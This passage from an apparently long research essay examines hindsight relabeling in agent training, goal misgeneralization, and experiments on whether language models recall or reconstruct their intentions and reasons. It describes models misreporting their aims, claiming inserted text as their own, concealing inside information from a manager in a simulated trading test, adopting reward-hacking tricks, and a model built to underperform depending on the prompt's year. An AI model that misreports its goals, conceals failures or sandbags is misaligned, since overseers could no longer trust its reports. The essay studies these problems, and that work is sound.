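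Zhao classifies goal misgeneralization as a form of delusional planning, and argues that rejecting bad targets reduces it. This is true of intermediate targets, since an agent that competently heads for an impossible one is pursuing the wrong thing. The argument less clearly applies to final goals. Skipper was still trying to defeat the monster when it planned to lose its sword, but it was wrong about what was possible. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could have reached the coin but ran past it.

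If relabeling makes every training instruction match an achieved outcome, a language model has no examples in which the right response is to report that a task is impossible. If a user then asks for a cold cup in a kitchen with a broken fridge, the model may instead do the most similar task it can complete. Keeping failed attempts in the training data with their original instructions would help, though a failure alone does not show whether the task was impossible or the agent did it badly.

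### Why relabeling might prevent wrong goals

There is a good argument that relabeling makes goal misgeneralization less likely. The classic failures came from agents trained on one goal, with one shortcut that always worked. Relabeling trains an agent on many goals, and no single shortcut works for all of them.

In a hypothetical version of CoinRun, the agent is given a place in the level as its goal, and the relabeled data covers 20 places equally. Running to the end reaches only one of them, so "go where you are told" and "go right" lead to different places for 95% of the goals. That is far more than the 2% that was enough in CoinRun or the 10% that some of the mazes required. Training would therefore strongly favor using the instruction.

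The incentive is weaker for the confusion that caused the original problem. Suppose the goals are written in words and include "get the coin". If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, every record with that label still shows the agent running there. The network can learn that "coin" means the end of the level and still follow its other instructions perfectly. Familiar words may help a model that has already learned what a coin is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Starace (2023) that gives agents task descriptions in ordinary language for this reason.

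Relabeling also selects goals in nearly the opposite way to the regret-based method, which favors tasks the agent does badly, where a wrong goal shows up. Relabeling adds goals the agent has just achieved. If an agent always leaves cups in the fridge, relabeling will produce more examples of cups in fridges and none of cups in cabinets. The extra goals help only if the agent's behavior varies enough that some of them conflict with its bad habit.

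Defenders of relabeling also emphasize that it teaches an agent what its actions lead to, but that knowledge does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a better model of its environment could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently for the wrong goal.

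### Retraining on the agent's own outcomes

Most relabeling methods alternate between acting and training, so small biases can build up. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post about agents like the Decision Transformer, describes an agent that first learns from human examples, each labeled with its score, and then adds its own labeled attempts to the data. At first, the agent behaves like a high-scoring human. If it discovers a high-scoring way to cheat, the trick will still be rare in its data, so it should adopt the trick gradually, and people may have time to notice.

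As a simplified example, suppose that 0.1% of an agent's attempts use a trick, that these attempts are three times more likely than others to get a high score, and that each round trains the agent to copy the high-scoring attempts from the round before. The odds of using the trick then triple each round, so it appears in about 3% of attempts after three rounds, 42% after six and 98% after ten.

The post suggests keeping a fixed share of human examples in the data, such as half. In the same calculation, this reduces the figure after ten rounds to about 16%, but the figure keeps rising in later rounds and levels off near 50%. Human examples therefore slow and limit the change but don't prevent it. They may also do nothing to correct an agent that had a wrong goal from the start, a problem the post leaves open. It proposes training such agents in small test worlds with known ways to cheat, to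 see whether cheating appears gradually or suddenly.

Shah and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent's learning from its own experience temporarily went wrong. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While it was clumsy, chopping better always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. More of its own data eventually corrected the mistake, because the reward stayed low when trees were scarce. A method that relabeled the goal of each attempt as whatever the agent had managed to chop would have removed that signal.

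Corrections may also fail to carry over to new situations. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose behavior depended on the year in the prompt. Training on tasks dated 2025 improved its work on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks dated 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks did not help with the 2027 ones. They designed the model to behave this way, so the result shows that such a pattern is possible but is not evidence that it is common.

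### When the goal is missing or vague

Relabeled training gives an agent a clear goal every time, but users often don't. With a vague request, an ideal copying agent would act as if it had guessed the goal:

P(action | situation, request) = the sum, over all goals g, of P(g | situation, request) × π(action | situation, g).

An agent's guess about what an ambiguous instruction means depends partly on how common each goal was in training. Suppose "deal with this mug" could mean either putting it in the fridge or cooling it and then putting it in the cabinet, and the fridge label was nine times as common in that situation. The agent would leave the mug in the fridge 90% of the time. A surplus of easy goals could therefore change what an agent does by default, even if it follows clear instructions perfectly.

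Further training might strengthen this default. Barzdukas and colleagues analyze a model as a mixture of fixed policies whose weights change during reinforcement learning. They prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward and the mixture also contains a worse one, the gap in weight between the tied policies grows in favor of the one that started with more. If users accept either treatment of the mug, an initial preference for the fridge could grow even though users don't reward it over the alternative.

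Brown and Young's agents had no goal as an input, so they give some idea of how an agent behaves without any instruction. When they met two objects that had not appeared together in training, they did not choose at random. A single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents can therefore have stable preferences in situations their training never covered, and a relabeled agent may have them too when its instruction is missing.

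### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare goal misgeneralization with and without relabeling, all else equal. Studies of relabeling usually measure how quickly and how well agents learn. For example, *Generalized Hindsight* (Li et al.) compares its method with random relabeling and with no relabeling, but only on those measures.

A version of the game with keys and chests would be a good place to start. The agent would receive an instruction to collect keys or to open chests, and training levels would have few keys and many chests. The experimenters would train four agents:

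1. One learns only from attempts under the instructions it was given.
2. One also learns from relabeled copies of those attempts, and keeps the failures.
3. One copies only attempts labeled as successes, including relabeled ones.
4. One receives the relabeled goals as real instructions and attempts them from scratch.

Relabeling rewrites goals after the fact and also changes the mix of goals, so the fourth agent is needed to separate the two effects. If it misgeneralizes as often as the second and third agents, the mix is probably responsible. If it misgeneralizes less often, the rewriting itself may be harmful.

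All four agents would then play levels with many keys and few chests, with the instruction to open chests. The experimenters should count competent key-collecting separately from incompetent behavior, as Langosco and colleagues did for the equivalent failures in CoinRun. They should also compare agents with similar success rates in training, which may mean training the first agent for longer. Otherwise, that agent could seem to have better goals only because it is too incompetent to pursue a wrong one.

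Repeating the experiment with different shares of distinguishing levels, from none to 10%, would show how large any effect is. If relabeling protects against wrong goals, agents trained with it should need fewer of these levels. A language-model version could use test kitchens in ALFWorld. A cup that is already cold would show whether the agent uses the fridge even when it doesn't need to, a broken fridge would show whether it substitutes an easier task, and a vague instruction would show what it does by default.

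## Whether models recall their intentions or infer them from what they did

We can ask an agent what it was trying to do. A household agent that has left a mug in the fridge could answer from some internal trace of its plan, by rereading its instruction, or by inferring its goal from where the mug ended up. These methods give the same answer when the agent succeeds at its task, so only failures can show which one it used, but relabeling turns the failures in the training data into successes.

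### People who defend choices they did not make

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for their reasons, people apply everyday theories about what usually causes what. These theories are often right, so a correct answer does not show that the person observed the process.

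Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had written the essay freely moved towards the position they had defended. When Bem and McConnell asked these participants what they had thought a week earlier, before the essay, the participants gave their new opinion. People in the control group remembered their old opinions accurately.

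In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, as Wu (2026) summarizes it in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that skeptical readings of this study mistake what introspection is supposed to observe. Knowing what one wanted is different from knowing what caused the wanting. A shopper can be sure which pair she preferred and wrong about why, and an agent might likewise report its goal correctly without knowing how it chose its actions.

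People can be wrong even about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants noticed slightly more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces looked less alike.

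Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had, so they could not have been describing their original choice. Others described the face they had picked, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. These participants evidently retained some trace of their original choice, even though they did not object to the swap.

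Hall, Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Earlier studies had mostly found discrepancies in group averages, whereas a swap can expose one in a single person's answer. *Choice Blindness* (2006) reports that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Supermarket shoppers who had picked a favorite jam or tea detected no more than a third of the swaps when they tasted what was supposedly their choice again.

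People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted if they had reached it through a wrong movement. They seem to have treated the movement as evidence of what they had chosen.

### A word the model did not choose

Researchers in the choice blindness experiments could change only the outcome. With a language model, researchers can also change the internal activity that came before it. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether Claude models consult their earlier states when they report what they intended.

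Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply (a prefill) and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could judge whether it intended a prefilled word by rereading the sentence and computing afresh what it would have said. It could also consult what it had computed before the reply, which may include a prediction of the word it was about to give. To test which it does, Lindsey recorded the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) for prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for each word. Lindsey then added the "bread" pattern to the activations on the original sentence, before the prefill. The visible text stayed the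 same, but Claude Opus 4.1 became significantly less likely to call the word an accident, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread.

Lindsey repeated the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

- Adding the pattern for an unrelated word checked whether any disturbance would have the same effect.
- Adding the right pattern only after the prefill, while the model read the question about its intention, did not produce a similar effect.
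- Asking the model to copy out the sentence checked that the added pattern had not simply overwritten what it was reading.

The effect was strongest when Lindsey added the pattern slightly over halfway through the network's layers. In other introspection tests on the same model, the best place was about two thirds of the way through, so the model probably uses different mechanisms for different kinds of self-report.

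Lindsey's experiment reverses the choice blindness design, in which Johansson and colleagues changed the outcome but not the intention, and most people accepted the new outcome. Lindsey kept the outcome fixed and changed the model's internal trace of what came before, and the model's answer changed. A model that judged only from the visible text would have given the same answer both times.

However, the trace need not be an intention. The added pattern activates the idea of bread while the model reads, and the model may only check whether "bread" fits whatever was active earlier. A person who had just walked past a bakery might make the same mistake. The result shows that some models use their earlier states when they answer, but not that they remember a plan.

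Claude Opus 4.1 and 4, the most capable of the nine released models in the study, showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed it to some degree. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and says failures remain the norm. In a related test, the experimenter warned the model that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time. The online version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds that none of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, so the positive reports were not just guesses.

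### The stored trace of the request

A language model stores a set of numbers for each piece of its prompt and looks them up as it writes, so it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for every new word. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B uses these stored numbers to judge whether someone else began its answer.

G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food", and the other fixed it, such as "Describe haggis". The model had to answer and then report whether the start of its answer was a prefill. They replaced one prompt's stored trace with its partner's and left the answer's text unchanged.

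When the model had freely chosen a food and correctly reported no prefill, giving it the trace of the haggis prompt could make it report one. This worked for all eight topics, though for some the swap had to come at the right moment. G. and Lindsey also tested the reverse, making the model begin its answer to the open prompt with "Haggis is". On five topics where the model reliably detected such prefills, it assigned a probability of 56% to 99% to having been prefilled. With the trace of the matching prompt in place, this probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

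The swap worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just as the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the request when asked, rather than keeping an earlier judgment. Similarly, Sen Sharma and colleagues saw a coding model keep rereading the task as it worked.

The second kind of swap closely resembles hindsight relabeling. The model's answer did not match its request, but when the experimenters substituted a request that did match, the model stopped reporting a mismatch. It still compared the two correctly, but the experimenters had chosen the request to fit the answer.

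G. and Lindsey also found a less explicit kind of recognition. Models that have gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, are much more certain about the next word when they are continuing their own text. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. In one family of models, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning on the assistant's replies, which is also how most relabeled data enters a language model. It is unknown whether relabeled examples would strengthen or weaken the effect. This recognition uses a different mechanism from the explicit reports, so a model could have one without the other.

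A model may have a trace and still not report it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into the first turn of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, removed the injection, and then asked the model whether it had occurred. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Signs of the injection were clear in the later layers but faded just before the output.

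The prompts had inconsistent effects, though. The same document reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The injection also shifted the Qwen model's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) likewise found that models detect less by default than they could. Removing the internal directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, so some models may give poor accounts of themselves because they have learned not to give better ones.

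### Noticing text that someone else wrote

Experiments without access to a model's internals have had mixed results. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept for each model those on which it always chose the same side. They then inserted text arguing for the other side into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether the text was its own.

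Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But its reports often did not match its behavior. When Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier answer, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still claimed the inserted answer as its own in 28% of trials.

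Some of the clues had little to do with authorship. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its judgment. On SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. This is working backwards from the result, and it occurred without any known relabeling. Claude Opus 4.6 made a different error on these tasks, disowning even most of its own successes.

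When Wang and colleagues replaced part of a conversation and asked models only to continue it, the models almost never remarked on the change. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied harmful requests in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* and found that, about a quarter of the time, ten open models said they had intended text that had been inserted.

### Choices that were never made

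All these tests assume that the model had an intention it could recall. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes cases in which it had none. Shkolnikov showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options, told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which one it had chosen.

The answers ranged over all ten options, but the model cannot have chosen different options in different runs before that question. A model's state depends on the text it has processed, and that text was identical in every run until the answer. The runs began to differ only when the program picked the next word at random from the model's probabilities. A model that answered "7" therefore chose it at that moment, although it presented the answer as a memory.

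When the prompt stated a secret choice, such as option 8, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability. They also recovered what the option stood for in all 160 cases. In another version, Shkolnikov had the program sample a choice and add it to the conversation. The models then favored that choice in about 99% of cases and gave explanations that fitted it, even though no reason for it had existed. If the prompt supplied a reason along with the choice, they gave that reason.

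This result is compatible with Llama's behavior when asked to think of a food. Llama usually settled on the same few topics, so that prompt alone largely determined its answer before it wrote anything, whereas the list of ten options did not.

A household agent will often have both kinds of intention. Its instruction is in the text, so what it was told to do is definite. But when it picked up the mug, it may not have decided whether it would later take the mug out of the fridge. If a user asks why it put the mug in the fridge, the agent may give a sensible reason that it came up with only when asked. A test like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which asks whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome were already certain, could show what the agent was responding to even if it had no plan to remember.

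### Standing by an answer

A model tends to keep an answer once it is in the text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but 13.1% when that answer was visible.

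The difference disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. On an easy task, the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the experimenters had substituted for its own, so it was not just copying what it saw. The effect depended on the words that marked the answer as the model's own. Every relabeled example also marks the actions as the model's own, because they appear in its turn of the conversation.

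Wu studied choice blindness in the kind of feedback that developers use to train models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their preferences. In 200 of the trials, Wu secretly replaced the response they had chosen with the one they had rejected. They noticed 9% of these swaps. As in the study of faces, some justifications fitted the substituted response and others fitted the original.

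Wu then tested fifteen language models as judges. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons, and the next message thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. When Wu removed the reasons from the conversation and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models became significantly worse, but six still noticed almost every error. Some models apparently compare the claim with the reasons they wrote, while others can judge the original responses again.

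The rest of the record therefore matters when a program relabels an outcome. If the program changes the request but keeps the agent's original thoughts about a cold cup, a careful model can check the new request against them. Rewriting the thoughts too removes that evidence.

Such errors may not show up in ordinary tests. Wu trained reward models, which learn from people's preferences how to score responses, on data with some preferences reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy on a standard test by only 0.9 percentage points. Similarly, a developer who checks only a relabeled agent's success rate could miss a change in how it describes its aims.

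### A false record, an unread record and a lie

Suppose the agent had to put a cold cup in a cabinet but left it in the fridge. When asked what it was trying to do, it replies that it was trying to put a cup in a fridge. This answer could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

The record in a model's context may be false. If a program has replaced the original request with "put a cup in a fridge", a model that truthfully reports what its context contains will give the substituted goal. That answer is wrong about the original request, but not dishonest. Schmidhuber's method deliberately creates this situation by rewriting the earlier commands in a network's memory. It could also arise if a developer gave an agent relabeled attempts as its own past experience. In ordinary use, however, the user's real request is still in the conversation.

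In that case the model may not have consulted the record. It could instead have seen the cup in the fridge and inferred that putting it there was the goal, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done in part when it claimed the successful repairs. A more accurate record would not fix this, because the fault is in how the model answers.

Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. For its false answer to be a lie, the agent would have to register that it was supposed to use the cabinet, and to favor the false answer because doing so would hide the failure.

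| Explanation | Request in the context | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| False record | Put a cup in a fridge | Restoring the original request |
| Unread record | Put a cold cup in a cabinet | Having the model quote the request before it answers |
| Lie | Put a cold cup in a cabinet | Making clear that the user already knows about the failure |

The last remedy is based on one of Shkolnikov's own experiments, in which a simulated trading agent had to tell its manager whether it had received inside information. The models leaned more towards concealment when the manager did not already know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. A simple error would not depend on what the manager knew. But the effect varied greatly with the wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was phrased positively and 8 when phrased negatively.

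A model can also give a false answer by chance, because its responses are sampled. Shkolnikov gave the models a log and asked a factual question about it. When the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one response in five was false, including some where the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability. Examining the model's probabilities or asking many times is therefore better than relying on one reply.

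Relabeling deliberately creates false records of what an agent was asked to do, but it is less clear that it teaches a model to ignore true ones. Most relabeled data consists of requests and actions, with no questions about what the agent meant to do, so it does not directly train a model to answer such questions in any particular way. The risk is greater if each attempt ends with a statement of the task. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 such attempts and every request matches its outcome. The model can state the task correctly every time by either rereading the request or describing the outcome, so training does not favor rereading. If 200 of the attempts are instead failures with their original requests and accurate statements of the task, describing the outcome will give the wrong answer 200 times.

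This process doesn't require the model to learn to lie. A model that infers its purpose from the result would give the same answer whether or not the user knew about the failure, and it might correct itself as soon as someone pointed to the request. That makes the problem easier to fix than deception, but users would still receive false reports from a model that shows no sign of bad intent.

### Asking after a miss

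The obvious test is to train models with and without relabeling and, after they miss a goal, ask them what they had been trying to do. In the experiments above, researchers questioned models as released or studied other kinds of training, so none of them included this test, and quite possibly nobody has run it.

A developer could train three copies of one language model in ALFWorld. The first would learn only from successful attempts at the original requests, and the second would also learn from failures relabeled as successes. The third would attempt the relabeled goals as real instructions, as in the proposed experiment with keys and chests, to separate the effect of relabeling from the effect of the mix of goals. No copy would train on questions about its aims.

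Each copy would then attempt errands that the simulator prevents it from finishing, for example by locking the cabinet once the cup is in the fridge. The experimenter would ask what it had been trying to do under several conditions:

1. The original request stays in the conversation. Naming the fridge as the goal here suggests that the model did not consult the record.
2. The experimenter replaces the request after the attempt with one that fits the outcome. A truthful reader should report the new request, unless it notices that its earlier thoughts contradict it.
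3. The experimenter removes the request but leaves the thoughts. This shows how well the model can recover its task from what it wrote along the way.
4. The simulator causes an accident, such as dropping the cup in a sink while the agent is carrying it to the fridge. Here, a model that works backwards from the result would claim that it wanted the cup in the sink.

The fourth condition is the closest to choice blindness, because the outcome was never part of any sensible plan. The fridge is a harder case, because putting the cup there was an intended step. The experimenter should therefore ask separately about the whole errand and about the last action, and count "I was cooling the cup for the cabinet" as correct.

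The experiment might not need many trials. If the third copy wrongly named the outcome 2% of the time and the relabeled copy did so 10% of the time, about 135 misses from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experimenter would also need to repeat the training several times, because two copies can differ by chance.

The method of G. and Lindsey could show whether any difference arose because the model relied less on its record of the request. After a miss, the experimenter would replace the stored trace of the original request with the trace of "put a cup in a fridge". If the model uses that trace to report its goal, its answer should change. If relabeled training has taught it to rely on the outcome, the swap should affect its answer less, because the model would already be naming the fridge.

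Li and colleagues' household agent has only about a billion parameters, fewer than any model in which G. and Lindsey found signs of self-recognition, so it might give poor answers about its aims with or without relabeling. A larger model would be a better subject, ideally on tasks long enough that the request is far back in the conversation when the model is asked about its aim. G. and Lindsey used short prompts and did not test agents whose own actions alternate with long stretches of text from tools and websites. In such conversations, the result is the last thing the model has read, so guessing the aim from it would be especially easy.

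## Whether training on reasons written afterwards makes explanations less faithful

Many language agents write a thought before each action, such as "the cup has to be cold before it goes in the cabinet". When relabeling changes the request to "put a mug in a fridge", that thought no longer fits, and a developer can keep it, remove it or write a new one.

An explanation is faithful only if the thoughts follow from the request and the actions follow from the thoughts. When the request is rewritten after the fact, the original thoughts no longer follow from it, though they came before the actions and may well have produced them. New thoughts can fit the new request, but they cannot have produced the actions, because the agent never had them.

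### What relabeling does with the agent's thoughts

AgentHER keeps the trajectory and changes only the request. In one of Ding's examples, the user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open on Sundays after 9 pm. The agent found no starred restaurant, and the new request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. Any thoughts the agent had about Michelin stars would remain in the training example.

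AgentHER's checks would probably miss such a mismatch. The model that writes the new request receives a summary of what the agent achieved and the original request as a style guide, but not the agent's thoughts. The second model receives the whole record, but is instructed only to check whether the observations support the new request. An earlier step discards attempts with contradictory reasoning, but it runs before the new request exists. The human raters judged whether each trajectory was a correct and complete demonstration of its new request, so their high approval rate is weak evidence about whether the thoughts match that request.

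Hindsight Supervised Learning avoids this problem because its records contain only observations and actions. The relabeler that Li and colleagues use does write a reason for each judgment about whether a step was relevant, but only the yes-or-no answer affects training. Its instructions for the shopping site are looser. There, the relabeler must infer what the user "intended" and also managed to buy, which treats the purchase as a guide to the intention, although it also compares the purchase with the agent's search queries. For an agent that writes thoughts, a developer could extend the method's mask to cover those thoughts, so that the model would read them without learning to produce them.

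ECHO, the method in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, lets a language model rewrite the steps as well as the goal. In one example, an agent exploring a set of rooms fails to pick up a grey key but sees a grey star on the way. ECHO writes the goal "Pick up the grey star" and a three-step plan for it, although the agent never touched the star. ECHO saves the plan in a written memory that the agent reads on later attempts, without changing the model's weights.

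Such a plan is advice for next time, so it makes no claim about what the agent was thinking. If a developer turns the rewritten steps into training examples in the agent's own voice, they do make such a claim. Ding built a version of ECHO that trains on its rewrites, to compare it with AgentHER. The resulting model solved 21.6% of the web tasks, about five percentage points less than with AgentHER. Ding suggests that rewriting can amplify errors in reasoning. The comparison measured only task success, so it does not show which model gave more faithful explanations.

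### Reasoning backward from a known answer

Developers have more experience with invented reasons in question answering. In STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, a model writes out its reasoning before answering and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When an answer is wrong, the program shows the model the correct one as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it, a step called rationalization. The new reasoning then enters the training data without the hint, as if the model had worked out the answer itself. Unlike hindsight relabeling, which keeps the behavior and changes the goal, STaR changes the reasoning for the same question.

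Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, study a related practice. One model receives a question and a good answer and writes the reasoning between them, and a second model trains on the result. The writer can see the answer, but the student will have to reason without it. Peng and colleagues worry that the student learns a direct, confident style that works only for someone who already knows the ending. They measure the reasoning's dependence on the answer in three ways:

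- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, ignoring words already in the question.
- Trajectory anchoring is the average, over every token of the reasoning, of H(next token | question, reasoning so far) − H(next token | question, answer, reasoning so far). H is the model's uncertainty, so the score is high if seeing the answer makes each next token much easier to predict.
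- Probabilistic anchoring is how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer. If the answer costs 2 bits per token to predict from the question alone and 1.2 bits after reading the reasoning, the score is (2 − 1.2) / 2 = 0.4.

Even honest reasoning should score above zero on the last measure, because it is supposed to lead to the answer. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale the scores against reference texts, including reasoning written by a model that had not seen the answer.

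| Instructions to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Share of texts low on the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| The same, in stronger terms | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the writer to hide the answer made the answer slightly less visible in the text but increased its influence on each next token. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, which requires keeping the bear in mind. In their method, the writer begins with an outline of the kinds of steps it will take, such as planning, inferring or backtracking. The outline may contain "calculate the ratio" but not the ratio. This method lowered all three scores.

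The writer still has the answer at both stages, however, so a wrong turn and correction in its reasoning may only imitate doubt. Lower scores make the text more like a real derivation, which should help the student, but the text still does not record how an answer was derived.

Students sometimes did much worse after training. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on ordinary backward reasoning. It fell to 40.0 with outlines, and to 44.2 with outlines from a specially trained writer. But the training questions contained little competition mathematics, so some of the loss may not be due to rationalization. Peng and colleagues do not report how a student trained on forward reasoning about the same questions scores on AIME, which would be needed to separate the two effects. They also measure how well the students answer, not whether the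 students' reasoning after training reflects how they reach their answers.

The results suggest that rewriting a relabeled agent's thoughts is risky. A program that knows the mug ended up in the fridge will tend to write thoughts that lead straight to that outcome. Telling it not to mention the fridge too early could hide the problem from a reader without solving it.

### Whether stated reasons do any work

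Models that were not specially trained on rationalizations can also give reasons that played little part in their answers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded their internal activity just before they began to reason. They averaged the activity that came before "yes" answers, subtracted the average for "no" answers, and used the difference to predict answers to new questions. Given one question that would end in "yes" and one that would end in "no", this method correctly distinguished them more than 90% of the time on most tasks.

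Cox and colleagues then added the signal to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, more reliably than equally large changes in unrelated directions. The reasoning sometimes changed to match the new answer. When asked whether a sentence about sports was plausible, one model now wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

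The signal was present while the model wrote both its reasoning and its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. Their other tests show that the written reasoning can also affect the answer. Replacing it with dots rarely changed the answer, but when they replaced it with misleading reasoning about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Bad reasoning inserted into a model's context may therefore change its answer even when the model doesn't need its own written reasoning to reach one.

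Reasoning seems to matter more when the problem requires it. On logical deduction, the early signal was much weaker, and writing out the reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues also tested one model trained to reason at length, and steering rarely changed its answers. A long errand in an unfamiliar kitchen may be closer to these cases, because the agent cannot know where the mug is before it looks.

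Another way to test a reason is to remove the problem it names. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose among several candidates, each with a short profile, and to say what was missing from one they rejected. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a year of death, taken from another film's profile, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

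The overall results are much more mixed. Among three models choosing from four options, when only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant one 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one. The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three with six options. The study's main planned comparison, which placed the same sentences in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned, was not significant either. The strongest effect appeared with six options and did not depend on the model's reason, since an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to an unmentioned candidate's. For about 32% of specific objections, the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

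Reasons given before an answer also seem more informative than reasons given after it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three other models would answer a second question about a passage, with and without those models' explanations of their answers to a first question. Step-by-step reasoning written before the first answer raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after it raised the share by 2.8 to 4.5 points.

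Much of this advantage came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions about the other models by 18.2 points on average. The later explanations had to be concise, which may also have made them less useful. So the experiment gives some reason to prefer reasoning written before an action to explanations written after it, but little evidence that either accurately describes what happened inside the model.

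### Arguing for what training rewarded

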